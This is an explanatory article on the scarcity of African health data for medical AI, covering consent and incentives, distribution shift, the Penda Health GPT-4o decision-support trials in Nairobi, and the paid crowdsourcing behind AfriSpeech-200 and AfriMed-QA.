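# Building healthcare datasets for medical AI in Africa: consent, crowdsourcing and incentives

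## Why African health data are scarce and how that limits medical AI

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from past cases to do part of a clinician's work, such as marking a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray or estimating a patient's risk of a stroke. Developers build it from records with labels, which are expert judgements such as a diagnosis or the outline of a tumour. Training adjusts the model's internal settings so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Developers then test the model on records not used in training. Both steps require representative data, in which the patients, diseases, equipment and care resemble those where clinicians will use the tool.

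African hospitals and developers have little health data. Most of the data behind today's medical AI come from the United States, parts of Europe and China, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). Africa has about 19% of the world's people, according to *Advancing AI and data science for health in Africa*, and Victor (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in global health*, puts its share of the global disease burden at 25% and its share of health professionals at 3%. So the places where software could relieve clinicians most have little data for building and checking it. *Paucity of Health Data in Africa* (Musa, Haruna and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "health data poverty", taken from earlier work, to describe a population that cannot benefit from a discovery because too few data represent it.

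### From a clinic visit to a training set

Cases are lost at each step between a clinic visit and a training dataset. When a nurse at a district clinic sends a woman with a cough for a chest X-ray, someone has to record the visit digitally, keep the image, link it to her later laboratory result, add a label and obtain permission to share the data before a developer can train a model on her case. Some people are missing from the start because they never reach a clinic. Gavi's *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?*, a November 2026 article on southern Africa, lists limited access to care among the reasons health data under-represent rural patients.

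Degoot, Koné and colleagues (2025), in *Health data issues in Africa*, judge that most clinical data on the continent remain undigitised and inaccessible outside the institutions that produced them. They also report that 51 countries use DHIS2, a digital platform for health data. Health ministries mainly use it to add up reports, such as the number of malaria cases per clinic per month. These totals are useful for planning, but developers cannot train a diagnostic model on them because the model has to learn from data on individual patients.

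Scans look more promising because modern scanners produce digital files. But CT and MRI scanners are scarce and mostly in large city hospitals, and a hospital also needs an archive for the files. Without one, images stay on the scanner's disk until staff delete them to make room, or the patient carries them home as printed film. Ismaila's *Breaking Barriers* proposes a shared African biobank for medical images. Health centres would contribute the scans, governments would set the rules, and technical institutions would run the storage.

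Even if the hospital keeps the X-ray, the laboratory result that would settle whether the woman had tuberculosis may sit in another database, run by a disease programme with its own funder and software. Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, called many digital health platforms "donor-driven and poorly integrated" in Global Issues' *African Countries Still Underfunding Health by as Much as 50 Percent* (2025). WHO/AFRO, the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, warns that parallel collection systems weaken the national one. When a hospital changes software supplier, the new system starts empty and years of clinical history effectively disappear, as Felixson-Yusuf, who worked at the Nigerian health-software company Helium Health, explains in THISDAY's *What Had to Exist Before AI Could Matter in African Healthcare* (2025). A national patient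 identifier limits the damage by connecting a person to her records, whichever system holds them.

Some labels depend on what happened to the patient later. A model that predicts death after surgery has to learn from registered deaths, and civil registration is patchy. Ismaila writes that four of 46 African countries had mortality data with coverage of 75% or more, though that count comes from a 2014 paper. For births, Kiragga, Iddi and colleagues (2025) report in *Data science without borders* that ten countries, with 19.6% of the continent's population, register at least 90% of births, while six countries, with 20.4% of the population, register fewer than 30%.

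Weak internet connections slow the sharing of health data. Only 28% of people in sub-Saharan Africa use the internet regularly, according to Victor, and a single CT examination can run to hundreds of megabytes. Storage is also scarce, as Africa has under 1% of the world's data-centre capacity and other countries handle an estimated 70 to 90% of its cloud traffic, according to Semafor's *Why we need to domesticate Africa’s health algorithm*. A hospital that wants to pool its scans online may therefore have to send them abroad, making them subject to a second country's law.

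Once health data are collected, specialists have to label them, and there are few specialists to do it. Nigeria has roughly one pathologist for every 500,000 people, against a global average of one for every 25,000, as Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026) reports. Outlining tumours for a dataset takes these pathologists away from examining patients' slides. *Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare in Africa* described expert labelling as costly and slow in 2020, and specialists are still scarce.

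Permission to share data is the last step, and failing to get it can undo all the earlier work. Kiragga and colleagues surveyed three institutions in September and October 2024: a health research institute in Senegal, a medical research institute in Ethiopia and the Douala General Hospital, Cameroon's largest referral hospital. All three kept their data for internal use. The Ethiopian institute shared data only through institutional agreements, and the Senegalese one required requests to go through the lead investigator and legal channels. The sample is tiny and the researchers chose it deliberately, so it can't be used to estimate an average for the continent. It does show that better computers alone would not make the data available, because the Ethiopian institute restricted sharing even though it already had 512 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor cores.

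Foreign donors pay for much of this record-keeping, so the 2025 aid cuts threatened it. In February 2025 the United States terminated the Demographic and Health Surveys Program, whose interviewers had for four decades visited households in poorer countries to ask about births, deaths and illness. Where governments register few births and deaths, such surveys have been a main source of data on how common a condition is. The damage to ordinary clinic records is harder to measure. *Exploring Perceptions of Leveraging AI to Improve Outcomes*, an August 2026 study, treats falling donor support as a threat to every critical health programme in the region. Omelo reports in *Inside the fight to reclaim Africa's data and knowledge* that about 74% of Kenya's research financing comes from outside the country. Both sources show exposure to funding cuts, but neither measures how much record-keeping has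 stopped.

The same August 2026 study also describes an "explosion" in available African health data over the past five to ten years, thanks to better electricity, wider internet access and digital health tools. This growth is consistent with scarcity, because clinics can enter far more data electronically than they did in 2016 and still leave developers with files that lack labels, identifiers or permission for use.

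### How many health datasets developers can find

In September 2025, GIZ, the German government's development agency, published *Africa-relevant open datasets*, a catalogue of 180 datasets selected from more than 500 that it screened on platforms such as Hugging Face and Kaggle, where developers exchange data. Healthcare accounts for 28 of them (15.6%), behind agriculture with 56 and just ahead of language processing with 27. Only 21 of the 180, across all fields, are image datasets. GIZ describes images as especially common in agriculture, where developers use them to detect crop disease, so fewer than 21 must be medical.

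The count of 28 is a rough minimum, because GIZ selected datasets for openness, recent updates and usefulness to AI, which excludes unpublished hospital archives. But GIZ cautions that a dataset with an "open" licence may still require a request or a research partnership in practice, and that a dataset from Africa may not represent the continent's variety. GIZ also miscalculates at least one percentage, giving 13 of the 180 datasets as 10.3% of the total when the correct figure is about 7%.

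The available datasets are also spread unevenly across countries. More than half of the catalogue, 104 datasets, is labelled "Africa-wide". Among single countries, counting datasets in all fields, South Africa leads with 11, followed by Ghana with nine, Ethiopia with eight, and Kenya and Nigeria with seven each. *Between the hype and harm*, an August 2026 review, found a similar imbalance in the research literature, with evidence on health AI concentrated in South Africa and Nigeria and little from Central Africa. Scans from a Johannesburg teaching hospital may not represent patients in rural Chad well, so a total for the whole continent overstates how much relevant data most countries have.

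Institutions hold more health data than they publish, but how much they hold varies. Out of 16 categories of health data, Kiragga and colleagues found 14 at the Senegalese institute, five at the Ethiopian one and two at the Douala hospital. The only category all three held was routine electronic records from health services. Anyone training a model on data from all three would have to start with those records, but the Douala hospital still used a mix of paper and electronic sources and had a three-person data team.

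### Does Africa hold 2% of the world's health data?

Writers on African AI often state that the continent supplies about 2% of the world's health data. TechCabal's *Africa’s AI ambitions stunted by data scarcity* gives this figure for "world healthcare data" without a source. GIZ also gives 2%, but for "global AI training data", a different quantity. It cites a 2025 journal article whose digital identifier ends in 1234567, which looks like a placeholder. Victor gives 1% and cites a "scientometric analysis", a type of study that counts publications and cannot count patient records.

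One 2% figure, for participation in genetic studies, is based on a proper calculation. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common among those with a disease. *A scientometric review of genome-wide association studies*, from 2019, found that 1.96% of participants in such studies were African American or Afro-Caribbean and 83% were of European ancestry. Later papers also found an imbalance. *Ethnic, gender and other sociodemographic biases in genome-wide association studies* puts the share of participants with African ancestry below 1.5% for 2005 to 2022, and *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* puts the share with European ancestry at 90.53% in mid-2025.

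The most plausible explanation available is that the figure for health data in general came from the genetic figure. Sheriff, in a technology newsletter, cites "less than 2%" for Africans in genomic data while arguing about X-rays, eye scans and skin photographs. Musa and colleagues support a statement about the gap in health data partly with a paper on human genetics. This explanation is an inference, and the similarity between two small numbers does not prove that one came from the other.

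The 2% figure is unsupported as a statement about health data, because nobody has counted the world's health data or agreed on a unit for doing so. One CT scan takes up more storage than thousands of typed clinic notes, so a share measured in gigabytes would differ enormously from a share measured in patients. Even in genetics, the figure does not cover only people in Africa, as many readers assume. It includes African American and Afro-Caribbean people, most of whom live outside the continent. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in genetics, where researchers have counted, people of African ancestry are badly under-represented relative to Africa's 19% share of the world's population.

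### What scarcity does to a model

For some tasks nobody can train a model, because the cases do not exist in usable form. MedicoPRESS's *Tanzanian AI Health Scientists Navigate A 'Data Desert'* describes a project on AI for mental health led by Jabhera Matogoro of the University of Dodoma in Tanzania. Matogoro decided to begin by collecting local data, so before any modelling can start, the team has to gather it from paper and half-automated patient files at selected Tanzanian hospitals.

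In other cases, a model built abroad exists but makes mistakes on local patients. Tuberculosis can look different on an X-ray when the patient also has HIV. Software trained on few examples of old scars from a cured infection, or of silicosis in former miners, can mistake them for active disease. Older X-ray machines also produce grainier images. Gavi's article notes that genetic tools for predicting disease risk can be less accurate for African populations because their developers relied on data from people of European ancestry.

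Scarce data can also leave a team unable to measure its tool's errors. Sang'udi Sang'udi, a Tanzanian medic, and his colleagues built Saratani AI, which examines images of cells for signs of cervical cancer and returns a result in under ten seconds. They trained it on datasets from the Global North. Sang'udi told MedicoPRESS that the lack of good local data might delay the rollout. Without labelled images from Tanzanian women, neither his team nor a regulator or hospital director can tell whether the tool works well in Tanzania or misses cancers.

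Some errors come from the choice of label and would remain however many records a hospital collected. Gavi's article describes a 2019 study of an American algorithm that used past health spending as its label for medical need. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with comparable needs, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores. A model trained to predict need from treatment records would make the same mistake in a country where patients pay when they receive care, because the records would reflect who could pay.

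### Distribution shift: a worked example

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on, and it can lower the model's accuracy. In the simplest kind, the frequency of the disease changes but its appearance does not.

A hypothetical test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it flags 90% of people who have the disease and clears 90% of people who don't. A specialist hospital, where 20% of patients have the disease, and a village screening programme, where 2% of people have it, each use the test on 1,000 people.

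| Out of 1,000 people | Hospital (20% have the disease) | Village (2% have the disease) |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| All positive results | 260 | 116 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 69% | about 16% |

In the village, healthy people are so numerous that a tenth of them far outnumber the sick. The general formula for the bottom row, with prevalence meaning the share of people who have the disease, is:

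sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A health worker who had learned in the hospital to trust a positive result would be wrong to do so five times out of six in the village. This matters in practice because real programmes are large. By December 2024, a South African programme with 33 mobile clinics had covered more than 450,000 people with AI-assisted chest X-rays for tuberculosis, according to Gavi's article. If 2% of a group that size had the disease and the software performed as in the table, it would find 8,100 of the 9,000 sick people and also flag about 44,000 healthy ones, each of whom would need a laboratory test. The extra testing may be worthwhile for 8,100 diagnoses, but a ministry has to know beforehand how much to expect so that it can buy enough tests.

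A formula can correct an AI tool for differences in prevalence alone using one local number, how common the disease is. Household surveys and disease registers supply such numbers, so ending a survey programme can impair even an AI tool that was not trained on the survey's data.

A change in sensitivity or specificity is harder to discover. The team has to run the software on local patients and compare its answers with a reliable independent test, such as a laboratory culture for tuberculosis. It also needs many confirmed patients, because with only 20, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With 100 patients the margin falls to about six points, but at 2% prevalence, finding that many means testing about 5,000 people.

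Once the team knows the errors, it can often reduce them without building a new model. Most imaging software gives each image a score, and the clinic treats scores above a cut-off as positive. Suppose a higher cut-off raised specificity in the village to 98% and lowered sensitivity to 80%. The software would then flag 16 sick people and about 20 healthy ones out of 1,000, so 45% of positive results would be right, but it would miss two more patients than before. Choosing between those cut-offs is a medical judgement that requires local figures. If no cut-off works well enough, developers can train the model further on local images. *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang, 2025) reviewed 24 studies and concluded that applications from high-income countries need this kind of recalibration before they will work elsewhere.

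Imported models can work well in Africa, as one did in the best-known test there. In 2019 Bellemo and colleagues took a system trained on eye photographs from Singapore and ran it on 1,574 people with diabetes in Zambia. It correctly flagged about 92% of the eyes with diabetic damage serious enough for referral and correctly cleared about 89% of the others. Nearly 23% of the eyes had such damage, so roughly 71% of the positive results would have been right. If only 2% had such damage, the same software would be right in about 15% of its positive results. Victor cites the Zambian study but still warns that bias in training data can compromise such models. It is reasonable to accept both the result and the warning, because success with one eye disease in one country is weak evidence about chest X-rays in another.

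For tuberculosis, Global Voices reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.7% for X-ray software in low-resource settings. The figure includes settings outside Africa, and pooling hides how far individual sites fell below the average. It also leaves out specificity, which is needed to work out the number of false alarms. Gavi's article proposes testing the tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, adjusting it, and testing it again.

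### Consent, crowdsourcing and incentives

Patients can consent to the use of their data in several ways. Under specific consent, a patient permits one described study or use, such as a trial of one X-ray program. Patients get the most information this way, but a developer with a new idea has to find them again, perhaps years later and at a different phone number. Broad consent covers a range of future research that nobody has yet specified, usually with some oversight. Developers don't have to find patients again, but patients have to trust others to judge uses they have never heard of. Tiered consent lets patients accept or refuse separate kinds of use, so they can agree to university research and decline a commercial product. Dynamic consent lets patients review and change their permission over time, usually through a digital service. It gives them the most control if they are online,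 but most people in sub-Saharan Africa are not online regularly. Withdrawal has a technical limit under all four types, because a hospital can delete a patient's file, but a finished model keeps what it learned from the file unless the developers train it again.

A consent waiver is a research ethics committee's permission to use existing records without asking each patient. The committee must approve research on people or their data before it starts, and it typically grants a waiver when the risk is low, contacting everyone is impracticable and the researchers remove names and other identifying details. Waivers matter for AI because it relies heavily on secondary use, which means using health data for a purpose other than the one the clinic collected them for. A typical case is an archive of ten-year-old scans, where many of the patients have moved or died. The drawback is that patients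 may never learn their data were used, and removing names does not always make the data anonymous. For example, software can rebuild a recognisable face from a detailed head scan, so careful curators erase the facial surface first.

Crowdsourcing is the collection of data or labels from many contributors through an open or semi-open call. The Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning gathering that met in Kigali in 2025, issued such a call for African datasets. Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues (2025) propose themed challenges that would encourage African healthcare providers to create, curate and share medical images. Contributors give different things. A doctor who writes an exam question for an AI test, as contributors to AfriMed-QA did, gives labour without exposing any patient's data. Someone who lets a researcher photograph a rash gives personal data. A hospital that adds brain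 scans to a shared collection gives other people's data, which raises the question of consent from patients who may not know about the call.

An incentive is anything offered for data or labour, such as money, prizes, authorship, training or a share of returns. Ethics committees worry about undue inducement, an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risks of taking part. Whether a payment is undue depends partly on who receives it, since a sum that is trivial to a salaried clerk may be a week's income for a farm worker. People can also easily discount the main risk of giving data, which is a later loss of privacy. Paying nothing can seem unfair, though, when a company expects to profit from the result. Benefit-sharing addresses this by returning money, access, products or capacity to the people or institutions that supplied the data. The return can come years later,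 and it can go to a clinic or a whole community instead of the individual donor. The terms remain unsettled when researchers pool data from several African countries, and *Africa Has The Science. Now It Needs To Govern Its Health Data* (2026) attributes the uncertainty over who benefits to fragmented national rules.

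## A general-purpose model in Nairobi clinics

The shortage of African health records would matter less if clinics could use a model already trained on other material. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, tried this with GPT-4o, a large language model (LLM) from the American company OpenAI. An LLM learns from huge amounts of general text, and users direct it with written instructions. Penda's trial was a test of the common premise that medical AI for Africa has to wait for African training data.

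### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe for people of all ages after three years of study and a year as supervised interns. Penda built its tool, AI Consult, into the electronic record the officers already used. When an officer moves on from a completed field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name or other identifiers. The reply arrives in under three seconds on average and consists of a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still reject the advice.

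*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. The officer had prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic, although the laboratory had found no parasites in the child's stool. A red alert advised stopping the drug and continuing with oral rehydration and zinc, and the officer removed the prescription.

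### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not, and each visit counted towards the group of the clinician who handled it. Korom and colleagues, who worked at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579.

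OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to look for errors in a random sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians read the notes without knowing that the study was about an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards. The error rates below are approximate because they are calculated from the paper's estimates of how many errors the tool would prevent in a year.

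| Part of the visit | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The physicians still found an error in about half of the treatment plans made with the tool. Patients reported no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

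The reductions also depended on management. In the first month, when officers had training but no ongoing coaching, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then appointed a coach at each clinic and told officers how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

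Random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong, but the outcome measure is weaker. The physicians rated visits from the notes, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with scores between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason for a separate test.

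### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

That test was a trial in all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

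The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had used AI Consult.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because clinics supplied unequal numbers of patients to the two groups. Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group.

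The trial did not show that AI Consult helped patients recover, but it could easily have missed a small benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Nairobi clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Such a diagnosis could matter enormously to one family but hardly change the failure rate among thousands of patients with coughs and fevers.

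The notes did improve with the tool. Among 2,000 visits that the Kenyan panel reviewed, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. Yet the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, or in how officers managed high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Running the model cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. That saving excludes the cost of building and maintaining the system.

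### Better notes and better care

A study in Kano, northern Nigeria, suggests that ratings of notes can overstate what an LLM contributes (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). At two private clinics, 21 community health workers, who hold a three-year diploma, examined 660 patients. They wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading an LLM's feedback. A physician examined and treated the same patients, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan. For 491 patients, the physician did not know which version was which. Earlier ratings were unusable because a software error had always put the original plan first.

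The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes also preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Measured against laboratory tests, the revised plans did not detect significantly more cases of malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia.

The Kano results make it risky to assume that harm fell by the same amounts as the 16% and 13% reductions in Nairobi, especially since the later trial also found clearer gains in notes than in patients' health. They don't overturn the Nairobi findings, because the Kano clinics used a different tool and less highly trained staff, and the workers' plans never determined anyone's treatment.

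### What stood in for Kenyan training data

Penda supplied local knowledge through the prompt, the written instructions that accompany each request to the model. The prompt described diseases common in Kenya, the clinics' resources and Penda's own protocols, and summarised Kenyan treatment guidelines. It also included examples of notes that should receive a green, yellow or red response. Staff could change these instructions without retraining the model.

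*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when officers using an earlier version of the GPT-4o tool had to press a button to request advice. The model had not been specifically trained on Kenyan patient data, and the prompt did not include Kenyan guidelines, but Kenyan physicians judged 99% of its responses consistent with local guidelines. This is the best evidence here against waiting for African training data, because the responses came from the model before Penda adapted it.

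Some of the mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. GPT-4o expanded "FGC" in one note as "female genital circumcision", when the officer meant "fair general condition". It treated an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also suggested tests and medicines that the clinics did not have. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses, whereas Penda's own audit of 100 early cases had found none. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice.

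The officers could overrule the tool, but this was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Agweyu and colleagues found that officers at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. This may be partly because the model's advice sometimes matched a mistake already in the officer's notes, so following it meant changing nothing. In Kano, Abaluck and colleagues found that workers followed about a third of the LLM's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

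Penda then used information from its own clinics to tune the new version. Early tests produced too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories, so staff relaxed the threshold for those alerts but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. They watched officers at work in every clinic and stopped the tool from asking for tests that Penda could not perform. About 13% of officers' ratings of the responses were negative in the first two weeks, compared with between 4% and 7% in later weeks. Some officers still wanted better coverage of Kenyan guidelines, for example on meningitis and heart attacks.

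Checking the tool also required local data. The three evaluations in Nairobi used expert judgements on 1,469, 5,666 and 2,000 visits as labels. Penda needed these labels to know how often the advice was wrong. A general model let Penda start without a Kenyan training set, but Penda still needed Kenyan notes and clinicians to adjust the tool and measure its errors.

Researchers disagree about how much training on local data would help. Korom and colleagues argue that instructions may be enough to adapt a capable model, while Agweyu and colleagues call training on regional data essential for building trust in their safety review. "Essential" seems too strong when the unadapted model already agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time. But none of these studies compared a model trained on local records with one given only local instructions, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

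### What patients agreed to

The 2025 study relied on broad consent, which patients gave through Penda's general consent form. Those who accepted the form allowed Penda to use their data, without identifiers, for research and to telephone them about their recovery. Patients accepted it in 77.7% of eligible visits, and the study left out the rest. The research ethics committee required no further consent, because the researchers used routinely collected data and patients received the care they would have had anyway. Patients could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study period, and none did. Korom and colleagues describe no separate notice about AI. GPT-4o also processed notes from the comparison group, because Penda ran the tool in the background for that group with its alerts hidden.

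Patients in the later trial received more information. Research assistants obtained written consent before the consultation and explained that an electronic tool that included AI would help clinicians. Guardians consented for children, and children aged 12 or over also gave their own agreement. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 declined.

It is less clear whether anyone could train a model on these records. In their account of consent and privacy, Korom and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI may do so. They say the study data will be destroyed five years after publication and the raw data will stay private. Penda used GPT-4o under a commercial licence for the trial, so the terms of that licence matter as much as the patient's consent form. Agweyu and colleagues plan to put de-identified notes and the model's responses in a public repository for reuse. Other developers could train models on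 them unless the repository's terms forbid it. Patients can agree to have AI assist their clinician without realising that their visit might later help build another product. A consent form could ask about the two separately.

### Other languages, images and paper files

Evidence from Rwanda also supports the case for general models in another language, though only for answering written questions. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers to record questions in Kinyarwanda based on typical patients, and kept 5,609 of the questions. Experts then compared answers from five LLMs with answers from Rwandan doctors and nurses for a sample of 506 questions.

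All five models outscored the clinicians in English. Google's Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. The experts seem to have preferred the models' fuller answers to the clinicians' brief ones, which may have widened the gap. The models were also asked 105 questions in Kinyarwanda. Four of them scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda despite being a specialised medical model.

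This test also depended on local labour. Nurses earned about $0.48 for each question they checked, and linguists about $1.13 for each one they reviewed. The community health workers who supplied the questions received smartphones for recording and had their travel costs covered, but were not paid for their time. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 5,107 local scenarios for a similar comparison in Kenya. Neither study involved live care. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to get closer to live care by recording real consultations between Rwandan health workers and patients.

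None of these studies tested medical images. Penda's approach suits text because treatment guidelines are already written down and can be included in a prompt. The appearance of old tuberculosis scars on a particular clinic's X-ray machine is much harder to describe in a prompt. To handle that kind of distribution shift, developers may still need local images to train the model as well as to test it.

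AI Consult also needs typed notes, and it responds when an officer moves out of a field on the screen. Penda had used electronic records since 2017. In 2019 and 2020 it added simple automated reminders, and within a year adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. Its Nairobi clinics have on-site laboratories and pharmacies, and officers write in English. A hospital that keeps some of its records on paper, like the one in Douala, would first have to change how its staff record visits. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards of care than Penda's, where there are more errors to prevent. That is plausible, but staff in a clinic without a laboratory cannot act on advice to order a blood test.

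## Paying clinicians and the public to write medical questions

Penda's evaluators needed physicians to read thousands of patients' notes to learn how often AI Consult was wrong. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers that developers can put to any model, is a cheaper check. MedQA, a widely used medical benchmark, consists of questions from American licensing exams, so a high score on it may mean little for a clinic in Lagos or Lilongwe. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) describes an African counterpart, built by paying 621 people in 16 countries to write 15,275 medical questions in English.

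They collected the questions on a website owned by Intron Health, a company that makes language software for African users. Intron had built the site for an earlier project in which it paid people to read sentences aloud.

### AfriSpeech-200, the earlier trial

Many doctors in richer countries dictate their notes to speech-recognition software, which makes far more mistakes with African accents. To reduce these mistakes, Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) released *AfriSpeech-200*, which contains 200.7 hours of English speech from 2,463 speakers with 120 accents. Nigerians supplied 142 of those hours.

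Speakers read sentences aloud from the website, including the punctuation, as doctors do when dictating. Most sentences came from Wikipedia, African news sites and medical abstracts. These sources contain few African names, so the team also took 140 template sentences, some written by clinicians, and filled the gaps in them with African names and cities, medicines and tropical diseases. The resulting sentences make up about 30% of the collection.

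New speakers joined as guests and could record up to 200 clips, or about 36 minutes of speech at the average clip length. Reviewers checked 10 to 30 of these clips, and speakers who passed moved up to "Paid" status, a name that suggests guests were unpaid. Paid speakers had to pause after every 200 clips while reviewers checked a tenth of them, and the team barred anyone who had more than 30% rejected. When reviewers rejected a clip, another speaker recorded the same sentence. If they rejected the second recording too, the sentence was removed, presumably because the text was at fault.

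Speakers earned $5 to $10 an hour, depending on the task's difficulty and their clinical experience. Olatunji and colleagues report that most were satisfied with the pay.

The recordings improved speech recognition for the people they were meant to help. Word error rate, the usual measure, is the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words of the correct transcript. On the clinical test sentences, further training on the AfriSpeech recordings lowered the rate for Whisper-medium, an open model from OpenAI, from about 39 to 24. On the 20 most common accents absent from the training recordings, errors fell by 44% on average.

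When the team trained Whisper only on the non-medical recordings, its errors on clinical speech rose to about 53 per 100 words, so accent alone did not account for the gain. A hospital that wants dictation software therefore has reason to pay for medical recordings, which cost more if clinicians make them.

The retrained model also got worse at other speech. Its errors on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings from English audiobooks, rose from about 17 to 42 per 100 words. Part of that rise may come from formatting, since the AfriSpeech transcripts contain numerals and punctuation that LibriSpeech lacks. The original Whisper also did better on a few accents, including Afrikaans and Kinyarwanda, though the test had only 49 Afrikaans clips and 14 Kinyarwanda clips.

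Even 24 errors per 100 words is too many for a doctor to sign a dictated note without reading it. The test was also easier than a consultation, because people read prepared text and did not talk over each other. *Performant ASR Models for Medical Entities in Accented Speech* (2024) kept only 2,844 of the 3,623 clinical test clips, because the rest lacked enough medical context. Intron later collected conversations as well, and *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) includes about 25 simulated consultations from Nigeria.

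### How contributors wrote the questions

The AfriMed-QA team recruited medical trainees and clinicians through medical associations, social media and people already on Intron's platform. It also recruited professors, whom it calls experts, from medical schools in Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Malawi and South Africa.

Trainees and clinicians typed in an exam question, the correct answer and an explanation. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others needed a written answer of one to three paragraphs. Contributors were told to use only African sources and to avoid preparation material for the American exams. Professors marked the correct option in their multiple-choice questions but did not have to explain it.

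Members of the public wrote the kind of question a patient might ask. Olatunji and colleagues compiled 472 conditions, symptoms and complaints common in African communities and turned them into prompts. One prompt describes a roommate who has stomach pain and bloating, suspects a peptic ulcer and is about to see a doctor. The contributor had to imagine the situation and write one question for a local physician. In the published sample, the contributor asked which foods to avoid "to help manage my symptoms", although the symptoms were the roommate's.

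A team of clinicians checked questions, answers and explanations against standard medical references. Only contributors with at least 80% positive ratings could add to the dataset, and each could add at most 300 questions and answers. People who wanted to rate medical answers as clinicians had to submit their credentials, and the team also checked public information about them.

Pay ranged from $5 to $100 an hour, depending on difficulty and expertise. The top rate is ten times the speech project's, which makes sense if this project lacked professors' time. Olatunji and colleagues do not break down the pay, so the typical rate could be close to either end of the range.

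Contributors paid per item, like the nurses who checked questions in Rwanda, earn most by working fast. Hourly pay removes that pressure but rewards working slowly. The cap of 300 reduces the risk that a few keen contributors fill the benchmark with questions that reflect their own specialty and habits, but it also limits what the best contributors can earn.

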